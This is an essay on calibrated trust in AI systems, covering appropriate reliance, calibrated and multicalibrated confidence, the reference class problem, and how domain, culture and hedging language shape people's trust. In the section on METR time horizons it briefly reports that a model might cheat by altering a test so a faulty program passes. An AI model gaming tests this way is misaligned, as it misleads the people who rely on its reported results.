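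Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

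The size of that loss depends on how well a perfectly rational person could have told the questions apart, which is hard to estimate when every question is different. Guo and colleagues' main method overestimates this ability because it lets the rational decision maker learn from the same answers that the method scores. They report that their conclusions held under a more cautious method.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But they increased people's willingness to follow the advice by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Appropriate reliance probably improved because most of the advice was good and people followed more of it, not because they got better at judging which advice to follow. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) also observe that explanations have rarely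 produced the benefits researchers expected from combining people with AI.

Guo and colleagues' definition is the same for everyone, but the appropriate level of reliance varies from person to person. Suppose another doctor disagreed with the program about the same number of clear images and casts, and did as badly on the clear images, but was right about only four of the ten casts. She should follow the program on the casts too, so her appropriate level would be 100 per cent.

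### When calibrated confidence is not enough

Many AI systems attach a confidence value to each answer, which could help people tell good advice from bad. These values are calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the X-rays that a program rates as 70 per cent likely to show a fracture do show one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that even perfectly calibrated values can leave a sensible person unable to make the best decisions.

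They call a person sensible if greater confidence in a fracture, whether her own or the program's, never makes her less inclined to diagnose one. In an artificial example with 200 X-rays, the program gives each one either a 40 or a 65 per cent chance of showing a fracture. The doctor has already looked at each X-ray and is either doubtful or fairly sure that there is a fracture.

| Program's confidence | Fractures when the doctor is doubtful | Fractures when the doctor is fairly sure |
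|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| 65 per cent | 20 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

The program is perfectly calibrated, since fractures appear in 40 of the 100 X-rays to which it gives a 40 per cent chance of fracture (upper row) and in 65 of the 100 to which it gives 65 per cent (lower row). The doctor's confidence is also informative, because 55 per cent of the X-rays she is fairly sure about show fractures, against 50 per cent of the ones she doubts. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy gets 145 of the 200 X-rays right. But under that policy, when she is doubtful, she must diagnose a fracture if the program gives 40 per cent and not if it gives 65. The best sensible rule is to diagnose a fracture only when she is fairly sure and the program gives 65 per cent, which gets 135 right.

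The program's values are right on average but wrong at each level of the doctor's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the values aligned with a person's confidence if a case in which both are higher is never less likely to be positive. They prove that, with perfect alignment, some sensible rule is always as good as the best possible policy. One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the program separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. In the example, the program would then give 60 or 40 per cent when she is doubtful and 20 or 90 per cent when she is fairly sure. She could diagnose a fracture whenever the value was above 50 per cent, and get 145 right.

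The most useful confidence value can depend on who is reading it. If a program rates an X-ray at 40 per cent, the most useful figure might be 60 per cent when one doctor is doubtful and something else when another doctor is. The 40 and 60 per cent figures can both be correct, because only the second takes the doctor's opinion into account.

The theorem does not show how often this matters in practice. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this in an online card game with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. They gained a point for a correct final guess, lost one for a wrong one, and received 12 pence for each point at the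 end.

Three groups of about 100 players had the same perfectly calibrated AI. The researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the least aligned group, they skewed the visible cards so that players' own estimates moved towards the AI's confidence and away from the true proportion. When players first guessed the less common colour in the pile, those in the two better aligned groups switched to the more common one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group.

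The groups also saw different cards, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's confidence values. The researchers adjusted for how good players' first guesses were, but players with different evidence may still have treated the AI differently. A fourth group gives better evidence because its players saw cards skewed in the same way as the least aligned group's. For this group, the researchers had recalibrated the AI's confidence to take players' own confidence into account, using data from about 300 other people. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players chose the more common colour about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong where their first guess had been right and weak where it had been wrong. Alignment therefore seems to help, although the recalibration helped only a little in this game.

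### Propensity, situation and experience

Some differences between people affect how much they trust a system but not how much they should. Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review of research on trust in automation helps sort these differences by dividing trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which the review links to culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task, the workload and the person's mood, self-confidence and expertise. Learned trust comes from what the person already knows about the system and from their experience of using it.

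The layers describe where trust comes from, so they don't match the distinction between what people trust and what they should trust. The table lists some factors from each layer and what each changes.

| Factor | Layer | Does it change how accurate the system is? | Does it change how much the person should rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust | Dispositional | No | No |
| Skill at the task | Situational | Only if it affects what she gives the system to work with | Yes, because it affects how good the alternative is |
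| Self-confidence | Situational | No | Only as far as it reflects real skill |
| Workload | Situational | No | Yes, if it makes checking more costly |
| Experience with the system | Learned | Only if she learns to use it better | Yes, if it teaches her when the system fails |

Propensity to trust is the clearest example of a factor that doesn't affect how much trust is correct. Someone who trusts machines readily will overtrust a bad program and may be well calibrated with a good one, but her disposition doesn't make either program more accurate.

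A person's attitude towards automation isn't a dependable guide to how they behave. In Singh and colleagues' 1993 experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected almost three times as many of the automation's failures as low scorers did. If complacent attitudes led to careless monitoring, high scorers should have detected fewer. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduces a newer scale, instead defines complacency as monitoring a system less often than one should, with failures as a result. That definition needs a standard for how often people should monitor, and the rule for checking provides one. People monitor less when automation is very reliable, which may be reasonable if checking takes a lot of effort and errors do little harm.

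Skill should matter more than disposition. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of them was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This only partly fits the example of the two doctors. The junior doctor could match the program by always following it, but real people in her position seem to overrule it too often or at the wrong times. The specialist should ignore the program if she can't tell when it is wrong, so the gains for stronger people suggest that they can recognise some of its errors.

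Experience is not a reliable sign of that ability. In another 2024 study, Yu, Moehring and colleagues gave AI help to 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently benefit more than stronger ones. Both studies concern systems older than today's language models. The evidence on skill and reliance also remains thin, since the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

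Research on language models has focused more on what people say about their trust. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average trust score of 3.43 out of 5, against 2.85 for those who used it less. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less than the others, at 3.06 against 3.35. The study did not compare any student's trust with how accurate ChatGPT was on that student's tasks, so we can't tell from these scores whether the frequent users trusted it too much or the knowledgeable ones trusted it about the right amount. The frequent users may have found tasks that ChatGPT does well, which would justify their higher trust.

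People's stated trust also only partly predicts their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their stated willingness accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in how often they did so.

Learning that a system makes errors should affect people differently, depending on what they already believed. In a survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49 per cent of respondents said that language models' falsehoods had not changed their trust, 20 per cent reported a small loss of trust and 31 per cent a large one. No change is correct for someone who already expected such errors at about the right rate. A large loss may be correct for someone who had not known about them. Two participants who were shaken by an example in the survey itself seem not to have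 known.

A little experience can also mislead people. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK each judged 15 predictions by a program that assesses skin lesions. The set of predictions they saw explained much more of the variation in their judgements than what the researchers had told them about the program beforehand, and their calibration did not improve steadily. Fifteen cases are too few to learn much from. If a program is right 85 per cent of the time, one person might easily see 11 correct predictions in 15 and another 14, which would give them reason to expect 73 and 93 per cent accuracy.

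## Can reliability be stated without naming a domain?

If a program classifies 85 per cent of skin lesions correctly, that figure was measured on a particular collection of lesions. On photographs from another clinic, with a different camera and older patients, its accuracy might be only 70 per cent. Every accuracy figure depends on a set of cases, even when nobody mentions the set. Since a person's trust is calibrated when it matches such a figure, the choice of cases can determine whether her trust is too high or too low.

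### Calibrated on which questions?

For systems that attach a confidence value to each answer, researchers define calibration exactly. A system has probability calibration if, for every value p that it gives,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

A user who adopts the system's confidence values as her own expectations will have calibrated trust if her questions resemble the ones for which the equation holds. The P in that equation is a probability over some distribution of cases. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) makes this explicit by defining calibration over the whole population that an algorithm scores.

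Suppose a supplier tests an assistant for shopkeepers on 1,000 questions. The assistant correctly answers 98 per cent of the 800 questions about sales tax and 58 per cent of the 200 about customs codes, which is 90 per cent overall. If it states 90 per cent confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated on the 1,000 questions. But a shopkeeper who believes the stated confidence will overtrust the assistant by 32 percentage points when asking only about customs codes, and undertrust it by 8 when asking only about sales tax.

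If w is the share of questions about sales tax, the assistant's accuracy is

0.98w + 0.58(1 − w) = 0.58 + 0.40w

which equals 0.90 only when w is 0.8. If the supplier wins many importers as customers, so that half the questions concern customs, accuracy falls to 78 per cent. The assistant is then overconfident by 12 points, although nobody has changed the model.

The assistant could instead state 98 per cent for sales tax and 58 per cent for customs. It would still be calibrated on the 1,000 questions, and each shopkeeper could now base her trust on the figure for the function she uses. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains why calibration on the whole set does not favour these separate figures over a constant 90 per cent. On his definition, predictions are calibrated on a finite set if they add up to the number of events that occur, so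 calibration lets people predict how many events will occur but not which ones. A constant 90 per cent correctly predicts 900 right answers in the whole set, but it predicts 180 among the customs questions, where there are only 116.

Language models have shown a similar pattern across languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) examined eight model families in more than 100 languages and found that models oriented towards English, such as Llama 3, were calibrated only in English. A test set of mostly English questions would hide this. Aya, which was designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Both models are now old, so these results illustrate the pattern but may not apply to current assistants.

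### Which set does a question belong to?

Looking up the figure for customs questions may not be enough for the shopkeeper, because her question may also be about ceramics, written in Portuguese and unusually long, and the assistant's accuracy may differ for each of these kinds of question. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. According to *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007), it arises when we want to assign a probability to something that we can classify in various ways, and the probability changes with the classification.

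People usually treat the problem as an objection to frequentism, which identifies probabilities with relative frequencies. Hájek argues that the main rival views have versions of it too, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. The shopkeeper therefore cannot avoid the problem by asking how confident she should be instead of how often the assistant is right.

In Hu's example, an algorithm scores people's risk of some outcome, and a score of 8 is supposed to mean an 80 per cent chance. Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. The table shows how many people with that score have the outcome in some of the groups she belongs to, assuming equal numbers in each combination of race, age and sex.

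| People with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80 per cent |
| People aged 20 | 80 per cent |
| Women | 67.5 per cent |
| White women | 65 per cent |
| White women aged 20 | 70 per cent |

The algorithm is calibrated for race and for age, but not for sex. The figure falls when the group narrows from women to white women, and rises when the group narrows again to white women aged 20. There is no reason to assume that another fact about Emily, such as a disability, would leave the figure at 70.

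Hu uses the example to dispute the common claim that calibration within groups makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone who receives it. She argues that this would require calibration within every group a person belongs to, which only a perfect predictor can achieve. Any other predictor gets some cases wrong, and those cases can be put in a group of their own. The 84 customs questions that the assistant got wrong form such a group, and its accuracy on them is zero.

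That group is no use to a shopkeeper, because she cannot tell whether her question belongs to it until she has checked the answer. She needs groups she can recognise beforehand. One traditional suggestion, going back to Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest group with reliable data. But narrower groups contain fewer cases. From 200 customs questions, the supplier can estimate the assistant's accuracy with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If only eight of those questions concerned ceramics, the standard error for ceramics would be about 17 points, too large for the estimate to be much use to her.

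### The same problem for justified belief

Reliabilists, who base justification on reliable processes, have a similar difficulty. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman called Smith who sees a maple tree through her window. Her belief that a maple tree is nearby is justified, and a reliabilist wants to say that this is because a reliable process produced it.

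However, the particular events in Smith's eyes and brain happen only once, and only a repeatable type of process can be reliable. Those events belong to many types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and recognising maples by their leaves is more reliable. Because Smith is looking through a window pane, she is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally an unreliable type of process.

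A reliabilist has to specify which type of process matters. Conee and Feldman want a general rule for this, not a choice for each case. The rule has to give plausible verdicts without covertly relying on some other idea of justification, such as having good evidence. They look for one in common sense, science and the context of the judgement, and call the prospects "worse than bleak". Bishop replies that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification. If he is right, reliabilists are no worse off than their rivals, but they still need a solution.

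An assistant's answer also belongs to many types. Even if a developer can identify the exact model, the answer is an output of that model in general, of that model on customs questions, and of that model late in a long conversation. For their discussion, Conee and Feldman adopt Alston's definition, on which a reliable process would yield a high proportion of truths across "situations of the sort we typically encounter". A corner shop and an importer typically encounter different situations, so a supplier who used this definition would have to decide who "we" are.

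### Groups that matter equally

Höltgen thinks the reference class problem is not really a problem. Different prediction methods may be calibrated on different sets of cases, and people can choose one they expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about. This is good practical advice, but someone who follows it has to name those sets first, so it does not provide a single reliability figure that serves every purpose.

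He also explains why an overall figure can mislead people even when all their questions concern the same subject. Calibration helps someone foresee the results of her decisions if it holds within sets of cases that matter equally to her. Suppose an importer receives 100 customs answers, each with 90 per cent confidence. Ninety concern parcels, where an error costs £20, and ten concern lorry loads, where an error costs £2,000. Going by the stated confidence, she would expect to lose £2,180. If ten answers are wrong, the confidence is accurate overall, but if all ten concern lorry loads, she loses £20,000.

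The confidence values were calibrated on the 100 answers, but she also needed them to be calibrated on the ten about lorry loads. The stakes therefore determine when she should check an answer and also help determine which groups of answers need their own figure.

### Calibration within many groups

One technical approach does not require anyone to find a single right group. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a system to be calibrated within many groups at once, and the groups may overlap. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, define it in terms of reference classes. Applied to an assistant's answers, their condition is that for every group S on a chosen list,

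|average confidence in S − accuracy in S| ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted error. The list can include groups that depend on the system's own output, such as all the answers to which it gives a confidence of 20 per cent.

To meet the condition, a developer finds a group in which the average confidence is off by more than ε, shifts the confidence values in that group, and repeats this until no such group remains. For the assistant that always states 90 per cent, the developer lowers the value to 58 for customs and raises it to 98 for sales tax. Each correction makes the values better predictions by reducing the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Together, these two corrections reduce it from 0.090 to 0.064. This average cannot fall below zero, and if no group is too small, each correction lowers it by at least some minimum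 amount, so the process has to end.

The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows much faster as the rarest group becomes rarer. A developer can therefore cover thousands of common kinds of question more easily than one very unusual kind.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies the method to groups of prompts. If medicine is one of the groups, a multicalibrated system's confidence values will be right on average across medical questions. They could still be too high for drug doses and too low for anatomy, unless those topics are also groups. If every possible question were its own group, the system would have to give the best possible probability for each one, and no developer could collect enough data to ensure that.

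Someone still has to choose the groups. Suppose that half of the 200 customs questions are about food and half are about clothing, and that the assistant gets 30 per cent of the food questions and 86 per cent of the clothing questions right. If it states 58 per cent confidence for every customs question, it is still calibrated within both groups on the supplier's list, customs and sales tax. But a food importer who believes that figure overtrusts the assistant by 28 percentage points. The supplier could have prevented this by adding food to the list, but only if somebody had thought of it. Hu accepts that multicalibration may make more predictions correct, but thinks it helps clarify what a score means only to the extent that it comes closer to solving the reference class problem.

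Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic, because disagreements between models can reveal groups that nobody has thought of. Suppose two models predict whether patients will return to hospital, and both match the records in every group tested so far. But for 1,000 patients, one model predicts a 30 per cent chance and the other 50 per cent, so those patients form a new group. Whatever share of them returns, at least one model is off by 10 points or more, and a developer can correct that model. By their rough estimate, about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 cases would bring two fairly accurate models within 5 points of each other on 95 per cent of cases.

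That result is a good answer to the worry that predictions about large populations are arbitrary. It helps less when two models share a fault, for example if two assistants both state 58 per cent for every customs question. It also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, so a system that was multicalibrated on last year's questions may not be multicalibrated on next year's.

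Roth and Tolbert also accept that the problem remains for a single prediction. Doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 per cent risk of breast cancer. Höltgen presumes that this figure came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Other doctors might have categorised her differently and given her a different figure.

### What counts as success

People who agree on the tasks may still disagree about how often a model must succeed at them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a skilled person would need. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent reliability, and of 27 minutes at 80 per cent. A manager who gave the model tasks of the longer length should expect half of them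 to fail. If she could accept only one failure in five, she would have to keep to tasks of less than half an hour.

The rules for scoring can matter even more. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. A model might cheat by altering a test so that a faulty program passes. Someone who wants a working program should count that as a failure, and in Jacovi and Miller's terms, her contract would have to include that rule. Until she chooses a rule, she cannot tell which of METR's estimates her trust should match.

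### Does people's trust follow the domain?

People do vary their trust from task to task, although researchers have rarely checked whether it varies in the right way.

Early research on trust in automation concentrated on military, security and industrial systems. To find out whether its results applied elsewhere, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, surveyed about 150 military cadets, students and older adults, using 16 short stories about consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. In each story an automatic device either worked or failed, and either supplied information or made a decision. In one, a pacemaker adjusts to a patient's activity and works without trouble for six months. In another, a weather radio that should warn a rancher of storms within 15 miles warns him of one over 500 miles away. The domain's effect on trust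 depended on the device's reliability, whether it supplied information or made a decision, and which group was responding.

Differences in trust between domains were not necessarily mistakes, even though every domain had both reliable and unreliable devices. A single story is weak evidence about a device, so readers may reasonably have added what they already knew about pacemakers and weather radios. Also, none of them had to depend on the devices in the stories.

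More recent surveys ask people about language models they use. The students in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising and least for entertainment and citations. Their doubts about citations were sensible, since ChatGPT was known to get them wrong. One postgraduate said he had started to trust it for gathering information until he looked up its references and found they did not exist.

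Yet the students who trusted ChatGPT's citations more also tended to trust it more overall, and this was the strongest correlation with overall trust in the study. The study interprets this as automation bias, a tendency to accept automated output uncritically, but some students may simply have given high ratings to everything. Computer science students trusted ChatGPT more than other students did only for proofreading and writing, and surprisingly not for coding.

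The same study cites earlier research in which people were less confident in AI for medicine and law than for tasks with a clear right answer, such as coding. Ryser and colleagues also mention a study by Mendel and colleagues in which people thought language models were less reliable than search engines for health questions. In Ryser and colleagues' own survey, 11 per cent of respondents said they consciously adapted their trust to the situation. The participant who would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in unfamiliar fields relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchasing decisions.

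Some of this caution is probably justified, because Ryser and colleagues also cite reports that language models often get citations and medical content wrong. But an assistant's advice about which kettle to buy isn't necessarily more accurate than its advice about a rash, even if people worry less about the kettle.

### What holds in every domain

A definition of calibrated trust can avoid naming a domain by leaving a place for one. Let D be any set of cases and s any standard of success. A person's trust is calibrated for D and s if

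T = accuracy on D, judged by s

where T is the accuracy that she expects. The same formula works for medicine, customs and kettles. But nobody can use it to judge a particular person's trust without filling in D and s.

Some claims about a system hold for any mixture of the tasks in a test. If an assistant is right at least 58 per cent of the time on customs questions and at least 58 per cent of the time on sales tax questions, it is right at least 58 per cent of the time on any mixture of the two. This minimum can be much lower than the accuracy a particular user gets. If the assistant is right 98 per cent of the time on sales tax, a shopkeeper who asks only about sales tax and expects 58 per cent accuracy undertrusts it by 40 points.

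Comparisons between models can be general in the same way. A new model that gets 99 per cent of sales tax questions and 60 per cent of customs questions right is more accurate than the old one for every shopkeeper, whatever her mix of the two. A model that gets 99.5 and 55 per cent right scores 90.6 per cent overall on the supplier's 1,000 questions, higher than the old one, but it is less accurate for anyone who asks only about customs.

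The supplier would help its customers more by publishing accuracy for each kind of question than by publishing one overall figure. A shopkeeper who asks about customs three times in ten could then calculate that 86 per cent of the answers should be right. But if all her customs questions are about food, the correct figure is about 78 per cent, which she could calculate only if the supplier had tested those questions separately.

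## Does culture change what calibrated trust is, or only how much people trust?

If importers in Osaka, Izmir and Pittsburgh asked the same assistant customs questions and it answered equally well for all of them, they should all expect the same accuracy. But surveys and experiments suggest that their initial expectations would differ.

In Lee and See's sense, a group of workers can have a culture, just as a nation can. In Zuboff's factories, for example, operators who had already worked with computers trusted the new computerised systems more than other operators did. One person can belong to several such cultures, so nationality and profession may both affect a Turkish pilot's trust in an autopilot.

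Culture could affect how much people trust a system before they know much about it, and how they interpret its answers. It could also affect what they are entitled to expect of the system, or even what they mean by "trust". Universalists think culture only influences how people come to trust a system, while contextualists think it also helps determine how much trust is correct.

### Where people start

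In a 1994 paper, Yamagishi and Yamagishi compared questionnaire answers from 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents. Lee and See report that the Americans trusted other people in general more and thought reputation more important, while the Japanese placed a higher value on doing business through personal relationships.

Lee and See also cite two studies involving technology. In one, customers in Finland, Sweden and Iceland all trusted an online service with a simple design, but when the design was complex, the Finns were the most wary and the Icelanders the most trusting. In the other, differences in social trust between countries accounted for over 64 per cent of the variation in internet adoption. That doesn't prove trust led people to go online, since wealth, for example, might increase both.

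These findings don't show who was right, because none of the studies compared people's trust with how well anything worked. We also can't assume that wary people judge better. In a 1996 study by Yamagishi and two colleagues, people who were more inclined to trust predicted others' trustworthiness better than less trusting people did.

Experiments can give people in different countries the same system. Chien, Lewis and colleagues had 120 students in each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey supervise five simulated drones, identifying targets and preventing collisions. One version of the software marked predicted collisions on a map and left the student to change the route. Another suggested a new route without showing the predicted collision, and a third showed both the collision and a new route. Some students had no help. One alert in ten was false, but the suggested routes always avoided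 the danger.

Before the task, the American students scored highest on general trust in automation, followed by the Taiwanese and then the Turkish students. After using the software, the American and Taiwanese students gave it similar trust ratings, while the Turkish students again gave lower ones.

When the software offered a route without showing the collision, the Taiwanese students accepted 11.3 routes on average, and the American and Turkish students about half as many. The Turkish students accepted only 22 per cent of the routes they were offered. When the software also showed the collision, acceptance rose, and the countries no longer differed significantly. Students' trust ratings correlated with how many routes they accepted when they could not see the collision (0.30), but hardly at all when they could (0.09). The differences between countries therefore mattered most when students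 had little other information. This fits a finding Lee and See cite, that a person's general tendency to trust matters less as they get to know someone.

A universalist can point out that the best policy hardly depended on the country. Accepting every route would have prevented all collisions between drones and added a few unnecessary detours, yet no group accepted them all. The Turkish students also had more trouble with collisions than the others when working without help, so they had the most to gain from the new routes. By this standard, their low acceptance rate was a mistake, whatever its cause.

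Something other than national culture may have caused the result. The Americans were studying information science, while the others were studying business. The Turkish students used computers for about 18 hours a week, compared with 25 for the Americans and 31 for the Taiwanese. Chien and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out such differences as the cause. They also did not measure how far each student shared the culture that the experiment's underlying theory attributes to their country.

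The contextualist can reply by drawing on that theory, which classes Turkey as an "honour culture", where social hierarchies are unstable and people are slow to trust others and have little trust in laws and institutions. If institutions do let people down more often in such a society, low trust may be a sensible starting point for an unfamiliar system there, although it was still too low for this route planner. Even then, culture gives people evidence about what to expect without changing what would make their expectations correct.

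The same team's results on spotting targets also suggest that trust works similarly in the three countries. In *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues varied how busy the students were and how often one kind of warning was right, from 80 to 20 per cent of the time. These changes had broadly consistent effects across the three countries, although the students' initial trust differed.

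Some cultural differences in trust may reflect how much people mind a bad outcome rather than how likely they think it is. Chien and colleagues cite a study in which people in the Persian Gulf required more trustworthiness than Americans or Swiss people before they would trust someone. One explanation is that they mind betrayal more, which would be a reason to check more often but not to expect more errors. It is unclear whether this dislike would carry over to machines, particularly if machines cannot betray anyone, as many philosophers think.

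Low reliance can therefore have several explanations. In *An Empirical Model of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues compare an operator who works manually because he thinks he can do better with one whose culture makes him want to avoid even a slight chance of automation error. Both would show the same disuse. The first may be right about his own skill, while the second may know exactly how reliable the automation is and still dislike the risk.

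Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, describe a planned study that treats culture as a universalist would. About 100 Americans will share a sorting task with a program called Otto, which the researchers set to sort 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the pieces in time. At each of these levels, the researchers will model person i's trust as

Tᵢ = μ + β₁X₁ᵢ + … + βₙXₙᵢ + εᵢ

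where μ is average trust, each X is a trait of the person, such as the cultural norms they see around them, and each β is how strongly that trait affects trust. The last term, εᵢ, is whatever the traits do not explain. Culture appears in this equation only as a cause of trust, while Otto's capability is the same for everyone. The researchers will also adjust the speed of the task so that each person working alone sorts about 80 per cent of the pieces. Differences in skill should then have little effect on how much people ought to rely on Otto.

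### How people read a hedge

An assistant's wording can suggest how sure it is, even when it gives no percentages. "It's definitely Tarawa" sounds more certain than "I think it's Tarawa". But people use such phrases differently in different languages. Japanese speakers, for example, often say "I think" or "maybe" as a matter of course.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how models use phrases that express certainty and how people respond to them. Three models answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and added such a phrase to their answers. Raters then classed the phrases from one model, GPT-4o, as weak, moderate or strong.

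GPT-4o's wording varied much more between languages than its accuracy did. It answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly in English and 77 per cent in Japanese, but 59 per cent of its phrases were weak in Japanese, compared with about 4 per cent in English. In Mandarin, 80 per cent were strong. GPT-4o often left the phrase out, especially in English and Mandarin, so these percentages come from different sets of answers. Someone who read the Japanese phrases as they would read English ones would think GPT-4o far less reliable in Japanese than it was.

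To test how people respond, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer. They chose whether to use the answer or look it up later. The table shows how often people relied on strongly worded answers, and how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to the multiple-choice questions were wrong. Rathi and colleagues call the product of these two rates overreliance risk.

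| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that people relied on | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |

The risk was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. The Japanese speakers also relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese. Since the same people answered in both languages, their personalities cannot explain this difference. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may use these phrases differently.

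The figures for overreliance risk do not measure calibration. Someone who used none of the answers would have a risk of zero, however good the answers were. Relying on every strongly worded Japanese answer would give a person a risk of 14.85 per cent, even if she correctly expected 85 per cent of them to be right and an error would hardly matter. The participants also had no chance to learn how often the answers introduced by each phrase were right.

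Rathi and colleagues treat the Japanese speakers' tendency to discount hedges as a danger, and it would be one if the hedged answers were much less accurate than the others. But GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strong phrases. If it hedges most of its Japanese answers as a matter of convention, then a hedge gives a reader little information about any one of them. A reader's trust in an answer is calibrated when

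T = P(correct | phrase, language)

where T is how likely she thinks the answer is to be right. Suppose that an assistant's hedged answers are right 55 per cent of the time in English and 74 per cent in Japanese. A bilingual reader who relies on them more in Japanese has understood them correctly.

This supports the universalist's claim that one definition applies to both languages, since anyone could check the two figures by counting right answers. It also supports the contextualist's warning that a phrase may not keep its meaning in translation. The raters classed the French "je pense que c'est" as moderate and the Japanese "da to omou" as weak, though both mean roughly "I think it is". Each language had its own raters, who often disagreed, so comparing single phrases is only suggestive. Still, a developer who tuned an assistant's wording for English readers and then translated it could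 easily mislead readers of other languages.

The same problem can arise between groups who speak the same language. Suppose a program for reading X-rays adds "cannot exclude a fracture" to almost every report. Radiologists who know this may rightly ignore the phrase, while a patient reading it for the first time may think her wrist is probably broken.

### What people may rightly expect

Barber, whom Lee and See quote, said trust includes expecting someone to perform a role competently and to meet a moral obligation to put other people's interests above their own. Both expectations depend on the role, and societies can differ over what a role requires.

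If people may rightly expect different things of an AI system, they need different contracts. A contract, in Jacovi and Miller's sense, is a statement of what someone trusts the system to do. Suppose an assistant writes 100 business letters in Japanese. The facts are correct in 95 of them, and 70 of those also have the right level of politeness. A firm whose clients would take offence at the wrong level should expect 70 usable letters, while a firm whose clients don't mind should expect 95. Both firms can have calibrated trust in the assistant, although one trusts it more than the other.

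The culture that matters here is the clients', not the user's. A British exporter who writes to the more formal clients should also expect 70 usable letters, even if she has never thought about levels of politeness, while a Japanese employee who writes to an informal firm in Leeds may not need to think about them. The clients' norms are part of the setting in which people use the assistant, just as the rain and the one-way streets were part of the setting in which Kearns's friend drove. This helps the universalist, who can give everyone the same rule: users should expect as many successes as the assistant will achieve by the standards that apply to the task.

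The contextualist can reply that nobody could count the usable letters without knowing the norms, so culture helps determine the correct level of trust. That is true, and a universalist can accept it. The two disagree about whether the norms belong in the definition of calibrated trust or only in its application. The same question arises for Nyrup's view that a system's obligations come from the norms that should govern a practice.

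Custom alone does not determine what people may rightly expect. Lenders in some country might customarily ask women, but not men, for a guarantor, and a credit model might follow that custom. A woman with a good income could reject the custom and still ask how often the model is right about applicants like her.

Expectations of authority raise a similar problem. Chien and colleagues write that people in societies that accept large inequalities of power expect authority figures to be competent and well-meaning, and so watch them less closely. They predicted that Taiwanese operators would trust automation more than American or Turkish operators if their organisation encouraged its use. An employer who knows that staff will take its recommendation as a guarantee may well have a duty to test a program more thoroughly before recommending it. But the duty does not make the program more accurate.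 If the employer neglects that duty, the staff have a legitimate complaint, but they still trust the program too much.

### Trust and assurance

Yamagishi distinguishes trust, which is expecting someone to behave well because of what they are like, from assurance, which is expecting it because they would lose by behaving badly. A shopkeeper who gives credit to a stranger because he looks honest trusts him. If she gives credit to a neighbour whom the village would shun if he didn't pay, she may have only assurance.

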